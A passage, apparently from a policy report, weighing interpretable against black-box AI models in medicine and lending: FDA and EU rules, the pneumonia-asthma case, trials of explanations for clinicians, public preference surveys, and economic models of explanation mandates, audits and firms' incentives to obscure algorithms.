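The 2026 guidance made the reward somewhat larger. Software that gives one specific answer still fails the third condition, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy covers a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. The National Law Review noted that the FDA had removed most of the language that made software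 for urgent decisions fail the third condition, but the fourth condition still excludes such software.

A software company weighs its own costs when deciding whether to pursue the exemption. The standard application fee for the most common route to market was $24,335 in fiscal 2025, and testing and paperwork usually cost much more. A company could therefore drop a more accurate black-box model to avoid the review, even if the harm to patients from the lost accuracy exceeded the cost of the review.

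The FDA may take a different approach to generative AI. In August, it announced a discussion paper on medical devices that use the technology (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. Neither criterion is interpretability, though a device may count as less independent if a doctor can check its answers. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, so the final rules could differ considerably.

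### Two laws in Europe

EU law has no equivalent reward. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from an independent testing body, whether it uses a neural network or a scorecard. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs such a certificate. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The maker must therefore provide the clinical evidence required by the device law and, from August 2028, ensure that users can interpret the output, as the AI Act requires.

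Rights to an explanation help patients less than they help borrowers. The AI Act's right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency triage and health insurance pricing but not ordinary diagnostic devices. The GDPR's right seldom helps patients either, because a doctor usually makes the final decision.

Even the duty to make output interpretable may not last. In December 2025, the Commission proposed reforming the device rules to take medical devices out of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the proposal. The TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns against taking devices out of the AI Act in this way. The group has an interest in the outcome because it represents German testing organizations, which earn money from certification.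 The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Patient records and the asthma error

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers judged the network too risky to use on patients.

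*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that produced readable rules and had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. But a hospital that followed the rule might have sent such patients home without the intensive care they needed.

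The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They worried more about similar errors nobody had thought to look for. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression, even though it had learned the asthma pattern too, because a person could see the wrong weight and change it.

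Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted additive models to another dataset from the project, with 14,199 patients. They also predicted which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days of discharge, using a much larger set of records. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
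| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 of AUC on these pneumonia data, so the additive models roughly matched it. Hospitals in the 1990s gave up as much as 0.09 of AUC for interpretability because more accurate interpretable models didn't exist yet.

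The new model also contained the asthma error, and a doctor could remove it by setting one term to zero. It also rated patients with a history of chest pain as being at lower risk, probably because they had sought or received care sooner. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, reports the same pattern for heart disease. The rule-based system had found neither the chest pain nor the heart disease pattern, so its readable output had exposed only one of several errors.

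No AUC computed on these data could have revealed the asthma error, because the patients in the test set had received the same special care, so the error improved the model's score. Removing the asthma term would probably lower the AUC slightly while making the model safer. Some of the measured performance penalty in medicine may therefore come from correcting such errors, which is no loss to patients.

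Wider comparisons also show that interpretable models lose little accuracy on patient records. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models* (2019), Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. Machine learning appeared better only in the rest, where the testing was weaker.

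The more recent *Fast and interpretable mortality risk scores for critical care patients* (2025), by Zhu, Tian and colleagues, presents short scorecards for intensive care. Rudin is one of the study's authors. The scorecards performed about as well as APACHE IV, a standard hospital score, with at most a third as many parameters. Because APACHE IV is itself a regression, this result doesn't show that the scorecards match the best black-box model.

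Opaque models can have an accuracy advantage when the record includes free text. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, trained a language model on millions of notes from a New York hospital system. On five tasks, including predicting readmission and death in the hospital, its AUC was 5 to 15 percent higher than that of traditional models, which used structured data. A scorecard can't use free text directly. A hospital could use software to extract facts from the notes for the scorecard, but the extraction step would then be opaque.

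### Images

A scan has millions of pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a doctor, so researchers have tried to make part of a neural network readable. A prototype network stores typical pieces of its training images. It compares parts of a new scan with them and adds up the weighted similarities, so it can show a radiologist that a mass resembles three known cancers. A concept bottleneck network first estimates findings that doctors have names for, such as narrowing of a joint, and calculates its diagnosis from those alone. Both kinds of network use ordinary opaque layers to detect the similarities or findings, so a person can follow only the last steps.

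These designs are sometimes no less accurate than standard models. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. Its typical error was 0.42 of a grade, against 0.44 for a standard network. When the researchers replaced its estimates of two findings with the correct values, as a radiologist might, the error fell to about 0.3. *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions in digital mammography* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses prototypes to classify the edges of breast masses. It was no less accurate than a black box trained on the same images.

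In a larger test, the interpretable model performed worse than the black box. Mirai is a black-box network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms up to five years ahead. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, replaced Mirai's final stages with a simple comparison of the left and right breasts. In about 82,000 patients, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, against 0.71. Rudin's research group also took part in this work, so the developers had good reason to make the interpretable version succeed.

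The knee and breast-mass networks had narrow tasks where doctors already agree on what to look for. Mirai is meant to detect signs of cancers that radiologists can't yet see, and a network limited to a comparison doctors can follow will miss any signs that comparison doesn't capture. That probably explains much of the difference, though three studies are too few to be sure.

### Twenty more missed cases

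Small differences in accuracy add up when a health system screens many people. Suppose it screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a disease. A black box with a sensitivity of 90 percent flags 900 of the 1,000 cases. An interpretable model with a sensitivity of 88 percent flags 880, missing 20 more. If both models wrongly flag one in ten healthy people, and scores follow the bell curves used earlier for credit, AUC falls only from 0.965 to 0.959. Few published comparisons could reliably detect a difference that small.

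By the same calculation, the loss in the Mirai study looks serious. If one in ten healthy people gets a false alarm, an AUC of 0.84 corresponds to finding about 550 of every 1,000 cases, and an AUC of 0.79 to finding about 444. This is only a rough guide, because the real scores may not follow bell curves.

An interpretable model can recover the 20 cases in two ways. One is that its developers can find and correct a fault before anyone uses it. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients have a condition that, like asthma in the pneumonia data, looks safer in the records than it is. The black box finds 90 percent of the other 950 cases but only 40 percent of these 50, for a total of 875. The interpretable model, with the fault corrected, finds 88 percent of all 1,000, or 880, so a hidden fault that affects one patient in 20 is enough to reverse the ranking.

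The other way is for clinicians to correct individual mistakes. The interpretable model misses 120 cases, so to make up the loss clinicians would have to catch one in six of them, beyond any they would have caught with the black box. But if they wrongly dismissed one in 44 of the model's 880 correct alerts, they would double the loss.

### Do explanations help clinicians decide?

Trials give little reason to expect so many rescues. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians short descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without help, the clinicians judged 73 percent of possible diagnoses correctly. A good model's advice raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray the advice was based on.

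For some of the patients, the same clinicians saw advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. This advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Among clinicians who also got heat maps, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference of about 2 points could easily be chance. The explanations were supposed to protect patients when a model was wrong in this way, but they did little.

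Heat maps are rather vague post-hoc explanations, so reasons in medical language might work better. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested this with 116 dermatologists. The AI's advice alone raised their accuracy from 66 to 72 percent. Adding explanations based on the features dermatologists themselves look for raised it to 73 percent, not a clear improvement. The dermatologists did become more confident and trusted the system more, but without greater accuracy, that trust helps the company selling the system and not the patients.

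Tests of models that are interpretable by design are rarer. In another study led by Barnett (2024), in the journal NEJM AI, eight medical professionals classified patterns in recordings of brain activity. Their accuracy rose from 47 to 71 percent with help from a prototype network. This gain is large, but the study compared the network's help with no help, so it doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the network's reasons rather than its advice.

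*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) reports a large experiment outside medicine, in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see the model's short formula predicted its output better, but they were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them. Doctors know more about patients than most people know about apartments, so the result may not carry over, but no trial described here shows doctors doing better.

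### The critics and Rudin

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that explanations can't show whether an individual decision is right. A heat map might mark the part of a lung that contains pneumonia, but not whether the network reacted to the infection or to something else in the same spot. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume the network used the same evidence a doctor would. Ghassemi et al. recommend thorough testing on varied groups of patients instead.

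Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that post-hoc explanations give users a false sense of understanding, and that a duty to explain could push developers toward less accurate models. They think regulators should look at how a system performs in practice, including in clinical trials where the risk justifies them.

Rudin shares much of this criticism but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that if a post-hoc explanation can mislead a doctor, the hospital should use a model that needs none. Supporters of this view can cite 2HELPS2B, a six-line score that Struck, Ustun and colleagues published in 2017 to estimate the risk of seizures in hospital patients. Doctors can remember it from its name and use it without software. A specialist still has to read the brain recording to fill in most of the lines, so the score works partly because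 a human does the difficult visual work.

The two sides are mostly talking about different safeguards. The asthma error supports Rudin, because it would have improved the model's score in tests on past patients. A careful trial in new patients might have exposed it, but only after doctors had sent some people with asthma home. The trials of heat maps support the critics, because clinicians who saw the reasons still followed bad advice. Together, these findings suggest that readability is most useful to the specialists who examine a model before a hospital adopts it, because they have weeks to look at every curve, while a doctor may have only a minute.

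This is a problem for the American exemption, which does the reverse by letting software avoid a specialist review on the ground that busy clinicians can check the advice. The FDA excludes urgent decisions because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. But the dermatologists' result came from a non-urgent task. A safer exemption would also require the company to show that clinicians using the product catch its errors. The current guidance says only that some developers "may need to perform usability testing".

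### Who pays in health care

Patients bear most of the cost of a missed diagnosis. If each of the 20 extra missed cases adds $40,000 to the cost of treatment and shortens the patient's healthy life by two years, the extra treatment costs $800,000 and patients lose 40 years of healthy life. At $100,000 per year, a round number chosen for illustration, the health loss is $4 million, or 83 percent of the total. Patients bear that share even if they pay none of the treatment costs.

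The remaining $800,000 comes to $8 for each person screened. A public health system passes this cost on to taxpayers. A private insurer can pass much of it on through premiums, or may avoid it altogether. American patients often change insurers before a missed disease becomes expensive, and Medicare, the federal program, covers most people from age 65, so an insurer that expects to lose a patient has little reason to pay more for a better model.

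Hospitals pay for worse predictions when the price of care is fixed. Medicare pays most US hospitals a set amount per admission, and cuts payments by up to 3 percent if too many patients return within 30 days. In Caruana and colleagues' readmission data, a hospital that used logistic regression instead of an additive model would have lost 0.03 of AUC on a prediction that affects its income. Logistic regression would have been no easier to read, so the loss comes from choosing the wrong interpretable model.

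The clinicians' time is a smaller cost if they read the reasons only for flagged patients. Spending an extra minute on each of the 880 correct alerts and 9,900 false ones would take about 180 hours, or $36,000 at $200 an hour. Reading the reasons for all 100,000 people would take almost 1,700 hours and cost about $333,000, but it would be the only way to catch the missed cases, since the model doesn't flag them.

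Clinicians may also take on more legal risk. Software qualifies for the US exemption only if its maker intends doctors to rely on their own judgment. After a mistake, the company can argue that the doctor had the software's reasons and made the decision, even if the doctor lacked the time or training to spot the problem. Disclosure can therefore shift liability from the company to the doctor, and then to the hospital or malpractice insurer, without making anyone safer.

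A new EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, should by contrast make black boxes more expensive to insure than readable models. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured patient to prove a defect, and a defect is likely, the court must presume one. Companies will try to recover the insurance expense through license fees, so hospitals may end up paying it.

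The cost of regulatory review is largely fixed, so it is most burdensome for companies with few customers, as it is for small lenders. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients is an extreme case because its only customer is itself. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centers build and use themselves. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

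Correcting a model to protect patients can make its forecasts worse for insurers. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the pneumonia model with the asthma error is a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to people who get the usual care. Asthma patients do survive more often with the usual care. But a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care.

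### What the public prefers

Members of the public mostly choose accuracy in medicine when they have to choose. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries held in England in 2019. Each had 18 members, who heard experts and discussed the question for five days. They then picked one of three systems for each of four uses:

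| Use | Below human accuracy, full explanation | Human accuracy, partial explanation | Above human accuracy, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors reasoned that an accurate diagnosis saves lives and that an explanation of a wrong one is worth little. A stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment. In the kidney case, one group wrote, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In hiring and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations so that people could learn from a decision and others could find bias. A rejected job applicant, for example, can use the reasons to improve.

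The votes don't show how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. The organizers chose accuracy levels that made the options clearly different, so jurors compared a system worse than a human expert with one that was better. They never voted on a small loss of accuracy, such as a fall from 90 to 88 percent. A third of them thought it at least fairly important that a kidney patient get an explanation. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the jurors were more ambivalent than the main result suggests, and that other kinds of explanation might have changed their answers.

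*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) supports the main finding with a larger sample of 2,475 people across seven studies. Participants valued interpretability in many uses of AI, and more so when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when interpretability conflicted with accuracy, they put accuracy first under those same conditions. A survey that asks patients only whether they want explanations will therefore overstate their support for a rule that makes diagnoses less accurate.

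## How do explanation rules change what firms find profitable?

An explanation rule can make it profitable for a firm to explain its decisions well, but also to obscure them or risk a fine. The elasticity formula used earlier for credit splits a given cost between lenders and borrowers, but it doesn't account for firms changing their prices, their product or how hard they try to comply. Most research on these responses is theoretical, so it can show how a rule might backfire but not how often that happens.

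### A price war over free explanations

Explanations can reduce a firm's profits even if they cost nothing to produce, as Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) argue in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*. In their model, two firms, such as lenders, compete for the same customers. Each chooses its price and its quality, such as how accurate its predictions are or how quickly it pays out loans. Quality costs money, but explanations are free because software such as SHAP is free.

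Customers differ in how much they would pay for quality and in the kind of explanation that suits them. One borrower wants to know which factors counted against her, while another wants to know how much more he would have to earn. Apart from a fixed amount that is the same at both lenders, a customer's gain from a loan is:

taste for quality × quality − price − t × (1 − level) × mismatch

The level is the share of a decision that the lender explains, from 0 to 1. The mismatch, also from 0 to 1, is the distance between the explanation a customer wants and the one the lender's method produces. The amount t is what a customer would pay to avoid a complete mismatch. At a level of 1, the last term is zero because a full explanation contains everything a customer might want to know.

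Full explanations suit everyone, but they remove a reason to prefer one lender to the other. A borrower who likes one lender's explanations better will stay with it even if it charges slightly more, but once both lenders explain everything, she will take the cheaper loan.

Suppose t is €72, the lenders use very different methods, and the law sets one level for both. Quality costs enough that each lender spends €1 on it per customer in the market. The model's equations then give these results, with the fee measured above the cost of making the loan:

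| Level required | Fee | Average loss from mismatch | Profit per lender, per customer in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €72.00 | €18.00 | €35.00 |
| 0.5 | €36.00 | €9.00 | €17.00 |
| 0.9 | €7.20 | €1.80 | €2.60 |
| 1 | €0 | €0 | −€1.00 |

Each lender serves half the customers, so its profit is half the fee minus the €1 it spends on quality. Through the third row, a stricter rule hurts only the lenders, while customers pay less and get explanations that suit them better. In the last row, where full explanations are mandatory, both lenders lose money and leave the market, so the customers the mandate is supposed to help can no longer get a loan.

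However, the prediction that both lenders leave is open to doubt. At full explanation the mismatch term is zero for everyone, so the size of t should no longer matter. One lender could then offer a better service at a higher price and the other a basic service at a lower price. In the model, both lenders make a profit this way when customers care little about explanations. The model better supports the claim that explanations intensify price competition than the claim that they destroy the market.

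The 2022 paper also considers the case where both lenders use the same method. If customers care a lot about explanations, and the required level of explanation is high, the model has no equilibrium, meaning no set of choices that both lenders would stick to. Without an equilibrium, the model can't be used to predict what would happen, so this result doesn't show that customers would lose.

### Mandatory, optional or no regulation

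Mohammadi and colleagues compare a mandate with two alternatives. Under an optional standard, the policymaker sets a level of explanation, and each lender either meets it or explains nothing. Without regulation, each lender picks its own level.

An optional standard can attract no one. With the costs in the example, if the two lenders use different methods, neither would adopt a standard below about 94 percent. Above that, only the higher-quality lender would adopt it. That lender would also raise its quality and win customers at a higher price, while its rival would cut both quality and price. If the two use the same method, the higher-quality lender always adopts the standard, and both lenders' profits rise because they are no longer interchangeable.

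Without regulation, the two lenders in the example would both explain about 94 percent of each decision. They would hold back the rest, even though explaining it is free, because a small mismatch keeps some customers loyal and so helps the lenders avoid a price war. A policymaker who saw this might wrongly conclude that they were hiding something discreditable.

The 2022 paper evaluates each policy by total welfare, the sum of lenders' profits and customers' gains. A well-chosen mandate generally does at least as well as an optional standard. The mandate has no advantage when customers care little about explanations, because both lenders would then adopt the standard voluntarily. In a simplified version, where lenders can choose only between two prices and two levels of quality, having no regulation can be better than either a mandate or an optional standard. Mohammadi and colleagues think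 this version may fit AI-based lending, where interest rates may be similar across the market.

The version published in Marketing Science in 2025, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, models a policymaker who maximizes consumer surplus, which counts only customers' gains. It also finds that unregulated firms may settle on partial explanations. Carnegie Mellon University, where three of the four researchers work, reports that they favor flexible, optional rules over a mandate for full explanations. The 2022 results support the objection to full explanations but give less reason to prefer optional rules, because a mandate at the right level rarely did worse.

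A partial mandate would also treat applicants unequally, a problem that only full explanation removes. Suppose a lender uses a decision tree and must explain up to three factors per decision. An applicant rejected after two questions gets a complete explanation, while one rejected after six learns only half of the factors. If people from a disadvantaged group tend to have more complicated cases, they get less complete explanations.

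Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explanations are free, so their model omits most of the costs discussed so far, including staff to write and check explanations and any loss of accuracy. They justify this assumption partly by citing Rudin's argument that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Their results therefore apply to black-box models with explanations added afterward, or to interpretable models that are just as accurate. If interpretability did reduce accuracy, that loss would add to the effects in their model.

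The model also leaves out some benefits of explanations. Nobody uses one to correct a mistake in their file, and every customer gets a loan, so no one is rejected. In real credit markets, the people who most need an explanation are those a lender has refused. They usually see it only after applying, which makes it hard to choose a lender for its explanations. If few borrowers shop this way, the price war in the table would be much milder.

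### When explanations help the auditor

A firm's explanations may also reach a regulator, who can use them as evidence against it. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a firm whose algorithm might do something harmful without the firm's knowledge. A credit model might discriminate, for example, or a pricing algorithm might learn to keep prices high. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm and how hard to work at keeping it lawful. It picks x and p to minimize:

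C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p)mη(x)F

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| x | Explainability, from 0 to 1 | Starts at x₀, the level the technology has if the firm does nothing |
| C(x) | Cost of moving away from x₀, such as lost accuracy or engineers' time | Zero at x₀ |
| p | Compliance: the probability that the algorithm does nothing wrong | 0.8 |
| Ψ(x, p) | Cost of reaching that probability, such as internal testing | Falls as x rises |
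| m | Probability that the regulator audits the firm | 0.5 |
| η(x) | Probability that an audit finds misconduct if there is any | 0.4 at x₀ |
| F | Fine | €20 million |

The last part of the formula is the expected fine. The firm pays only if the algorithm misbehaves, the regulator audits it and the audit succeeds. In the example, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × €20 million, or €0.8 million.

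Explainability lowers one of the firm's costs and raises another. The firm's engineers can find and fix problems more cheaply in a model they understand, which lowers Ψ. The regulator's auditors also understand the model better, which raises η and therefore the expected fine.

To see which effect is larger at x₀, hold p and m fixed and consider a small increase in x. The cost C is at its lowest point there, so a tiny move in either direction costs almost nothing. The firm's gain per unit of explainability is then:

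saving on compliance − η′ × (1 − p)mF

Here η′ is the rate at which the chance of detection rises with x. With the figures in the table, (1 − p)mF is €2 million. If the firm saves €3 million per unit on compliance and η′ is 0.5, the gain is 3 − 0.5 × 2 = €2 million per unit, and the firm invests in explainability. If η′ is 2 instead, the gain is 3 − 2 × 2 = −€1 million per unit, and the firm does better by making its algorithm harder to understand.

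Suppose the firm considers raising x by 0.1, which would save it about €0.3 million in testing. In the first case, an audit's chance of success rises from 40 to 45 percent, which adds €0.1 million to the expected fine. In the second, it rises to 60 percent, which adds €0.4 million.

C doesn't appear in this calculation, so lost accuracy affects how far the firm moves from x₀ but not the direction. A firm that could explain its model without losing any accuracy might still prefer to obscure it, so whether accuracy and interpretability trade off matters less here than it first seems. Lambin and Raizonville assume a trade-off, and reproduce a version of the DARPA chart that Rudin criticizes.

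Higher fines can make explainability unprofitable. If F doubles to €40 million and nothing else changes, (1 − p)mF rises to €4 million. A firm with an η′ of 1 previously gained 3 − 2 = €1 million per unit from explainability, and now loses €1 million. In the full model, however, p and m also respond to the fine. A firm that faces a larger fine works harder to comply, and if p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, (1 − p)mF falls back to €2 million.

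Better detection benefits society in the model because audits take place before the firm uses the algorithm widely, so an audit that finds misconduct prevents the harm. If the harm prevented is also worth €20 million and η′ is 2, society gains 3 + 2 × 2 = €7 million per unit of explainability, while the firm loses €1 million. The firm has the strongest incentive to obscure its algorithm when explanations would help auditors most.

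### Audits, disclosure and minimum standards

If auditors can find nothing in the algorithm as it stands, the threat of a fine has no effect. The regulator doesn't audit, and the firm invests in neither compliance nor explainability. Lambin and Raizonville suggest that a regulator in this position consider a minimum standard of explainability. The regulator would first have to define and measure explainability, which they acknowledge is difficult. The EU faces the same difficulty in deciding when a credit model is "sufficiently transparent" under the AI Act.

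The paper says that having no audits might be better when audits push firms to obscure their algorithms. That may be true for explainability in the model, but without audits, a real regulator would also lose whatever help they now provide in catching or deterring misconduct.

Making firms disclose how explainable their algorithms are has mixed effects. If auditors find misconduct equally well in any model, disclosure always helps. The regulator assumes that a firm with an explainable model has probably checked it, so it audits that firm less. Firms then invest in explainability partly to be audited less.

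Suppose a supervisor has time for one audit and must choose between a lender that uses a scorecard and one that uses 500 boosted trees. The trees are more likely to have an undiscovered problem, but the supervisor is far more likely to find one in the scorecard. A supervisor who wants to find problems may therefore audit the scorecard, and lenders will learn that readable models attract audits. Lambin and Raizonville call this regulatory opportunism. It is most likely to backfire when fines are small and explainability does little to reduce the cost of compliance. They propose that lawmakers set the regulator's goals so that it doesn't favor easy targets, but they don't work out how.

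These results depend on who bears the burden of proof. In the model, the regulator must prove misconduct, so a firm benefits from being hard to understand. Lambin and Raizonville note that firms would have much stronger reasons to explain if they had to prove their innocence. The EU's approval process for banks' capital models comes close to this, since a bank that obscures its model risks refusal. Firms have more reason to obscure their models when the rules allow any model and rely on occasional audits.

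The model also has only one firm, and its auditors never accuse it falsely. A more explainable AI model could help a firm clear its name after a false accusation, which would be another reason to invest in explainability. Lambin and Raizonville don't estimate any of the quantities in the formula from data, so the paper can't show which real firms face an η′ of 0.5 and which face 2.

### A coupon policy in one sentence

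Firms that could comply may decide that paying a fine is cheaper. In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) measured how much profit a retailer would lose by replacing a black box with a rule its staff could say aloud, in order to compare that loss with a fine. The rule had to be the entire policy, not a summary of it, which makes it interpretable by design in the strictest sense.

The data come from an American electronics and appliance retailer that mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers before December 2003. Because the mailing was random, Zhang could estimate what the store would have earned under other mailing policies. He assumed a 45 percent profit margin and 37 cents in postage. He trained each model on 80 percent of the customers and tested it on the rest.

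| Who gets a coupon | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Everyone | $2.42 |
| Customers chosen by a three-clause rule that imitates a neural network | $2.59 |
| Customers chosen by a causal forest, a black box made of many trees | $2.78 |
| Customers chosen by a three-clause rule learned from sales | $2.80 |
| Customers chosen by the best neural network | $3.03 |

The best three-clause rule sends a coupon to customers who buy a lot at Christmas but spend little in spring, and to customers who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. It earns 23 cents, or 7.5 percent, less per customer than the neural network, but still achieves more than 60 percent of the network's gain over mailing everyone.

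How a firm derives its rule affects profit nearly as much as whether it uses one. The rule trained to imitate the network earns 21 cents less than the rule learned directly from sales, because it also copies the network's mistakes. A retailer that built a network first and then simplified it would therefore overestimate how much profit it loses by using an interpretable rule.

The loss might be smaller than 23 cents, because Zhang's algorithm builds a rule by adding the best clause at each step, which can miss the best combination. Trying every three-clause rule would have taken more than three weeks. With more than three clauses, the gap between the rule and the network was no longer statistically significant. But the test covers only one promotion, and Zhang expects black boxes to do better where customers respond in more varied ways or the firm has more data.

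The switch would affect customers more than the retailer. With either the network or the rule, the retailer would send coupons to about 18 percent of customers, but mostly to different people. About 12 percent of all customers would lose a coupon, and about 12 percent would gain one.

### When the fine is cheaper than the rule

For a firm with 10 million customers, 23 cents each comes to $2.3 million per campaign. Zhang compares this with the fine under the EU's data protection law (GDPR), which can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. He treats the fine as $20 million and assumes a 10 percent chance that the firm has to pay it, which makes the expected fine $2 million. A firm that cared only about money would therefore keep its black-box model.

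A firm expects to earn more by breaking the rule if its chance of being punished is below the profit lost by complying divided by the fine. With $2.3 million in lost profit and a $20 million fine, that threshold is 11.5 percent. If the fine were $40 million, it would be 5.75 percent. A regulator can therefore change a firm's decision by raising the fine or by catching more offenders.

This comparison is between one month's lost profit and a single fine. Zhang notes that a firm with a similar campaign every month would lose $27.6 million a year. Such a firm would therefore gain by keeping the black box even if it were certain to pay a $20 million fine once a year. With a $40 million fine, it would break even if its chance of being fined were 69 percent a year. These figures probably overstate the loss, since few months are as good for an electronics store as December.

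A firm would also weigh the long-term effects. The expected fine of $2 million is 20 cents for each of its 10 million customers, so an interpretable model would need to be worth only 3 cents more per customer for the firm to switch. Goodwill from customers who understand why they got no coupon might be worth that much, and so might easier training for sales staff. But competitors could read the rule and learn which customers the firm finds profitable. Zhang had no data on any of these effects.

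The comparison's legal assumptions are weaker than its arithmetic. A missing $10 coupon is unlikely to be serious enough to trigger the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Even where those rules apply, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests that a firm can comply without giving up its black-box model. Zhang chose a one-sentence rule as a cautious way to comply, acknowledging that lawyers disagree about what the law requires. The 23 cents is best read as the cost of a strict requirement that no major jurisdiction has adopted.

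Enforcement is also uneven. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang says that regulators tend to pursue large companies because fines based on worldwide revenue bring in more money from them. A small firm may reasonably expect not to be investigated. If so, small firms that ignore an explanation rule could gain an advantage over large firms that obey it.

### Does competition make black boxes good for customers?

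A firm's lost profit is not the same as a loss to society, because some of the profit may come at its customers' expense. In the Mack Institute interview, Zhang argues that the effect on customers depends on competition, because rival firms use accurate models to offer better deals, while a monopolist can use them to charge each customer as much as possible.

In the earlier pricing example, each safe borrower has an expected loss of €200 and values the loan at €500. If two lenders can both identify such borrowers, they undercut each other until the fee is close to €200, and the borrower gains almost €300. If there is only one lender and its model also reveals how much the borrower values the loan, it can charge nearly €500 and keep almost €300. A rule that forced this lender to use a cruder model might lower its profit and leave some borrowers better off.

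The result depends on what the model predicts. From a model that predicts only default, a monopolist can learn which borrowers are cheap to serve, but not how much they are willing to pay. Regulators worried about exploitation could therefore restrict the use of data on willingness to pay without restricting risk models.

Zhang doesn't test his general view about competition. His data come from one retailer and don't include rivals' prices. In Mohammadi and colleagues' model, explanations themselves intensify competition. If that is right, a lender with little competition may lose more by explaining its black box than by replacing it with an equally accurate interpretable model that it keeps secret.

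### Staff who would rather not know

In these models, firms give explanations to customers or regulators, but a firm's own staff also have to decide whether to read them. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had people act as loan officers for a private American lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. Participants could consult an AI's default predictions and, in many versions of the experiment, choose whether to see an explanation.

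In the main task, participants considered two unemployed borrowers, one of whom the AI rated as low risk and the other as high risk (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Explanations on Mute*). They could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both, according to the plan Chan (2025) registered as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents. Others received a dollar that depended on repayment, according to Altiorem's summary of the paper, *Preference for explainable AI*.

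About 80 percent of participants looked at the risk prediction, but only about 45 percent of those offered an explanation chose to see it. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

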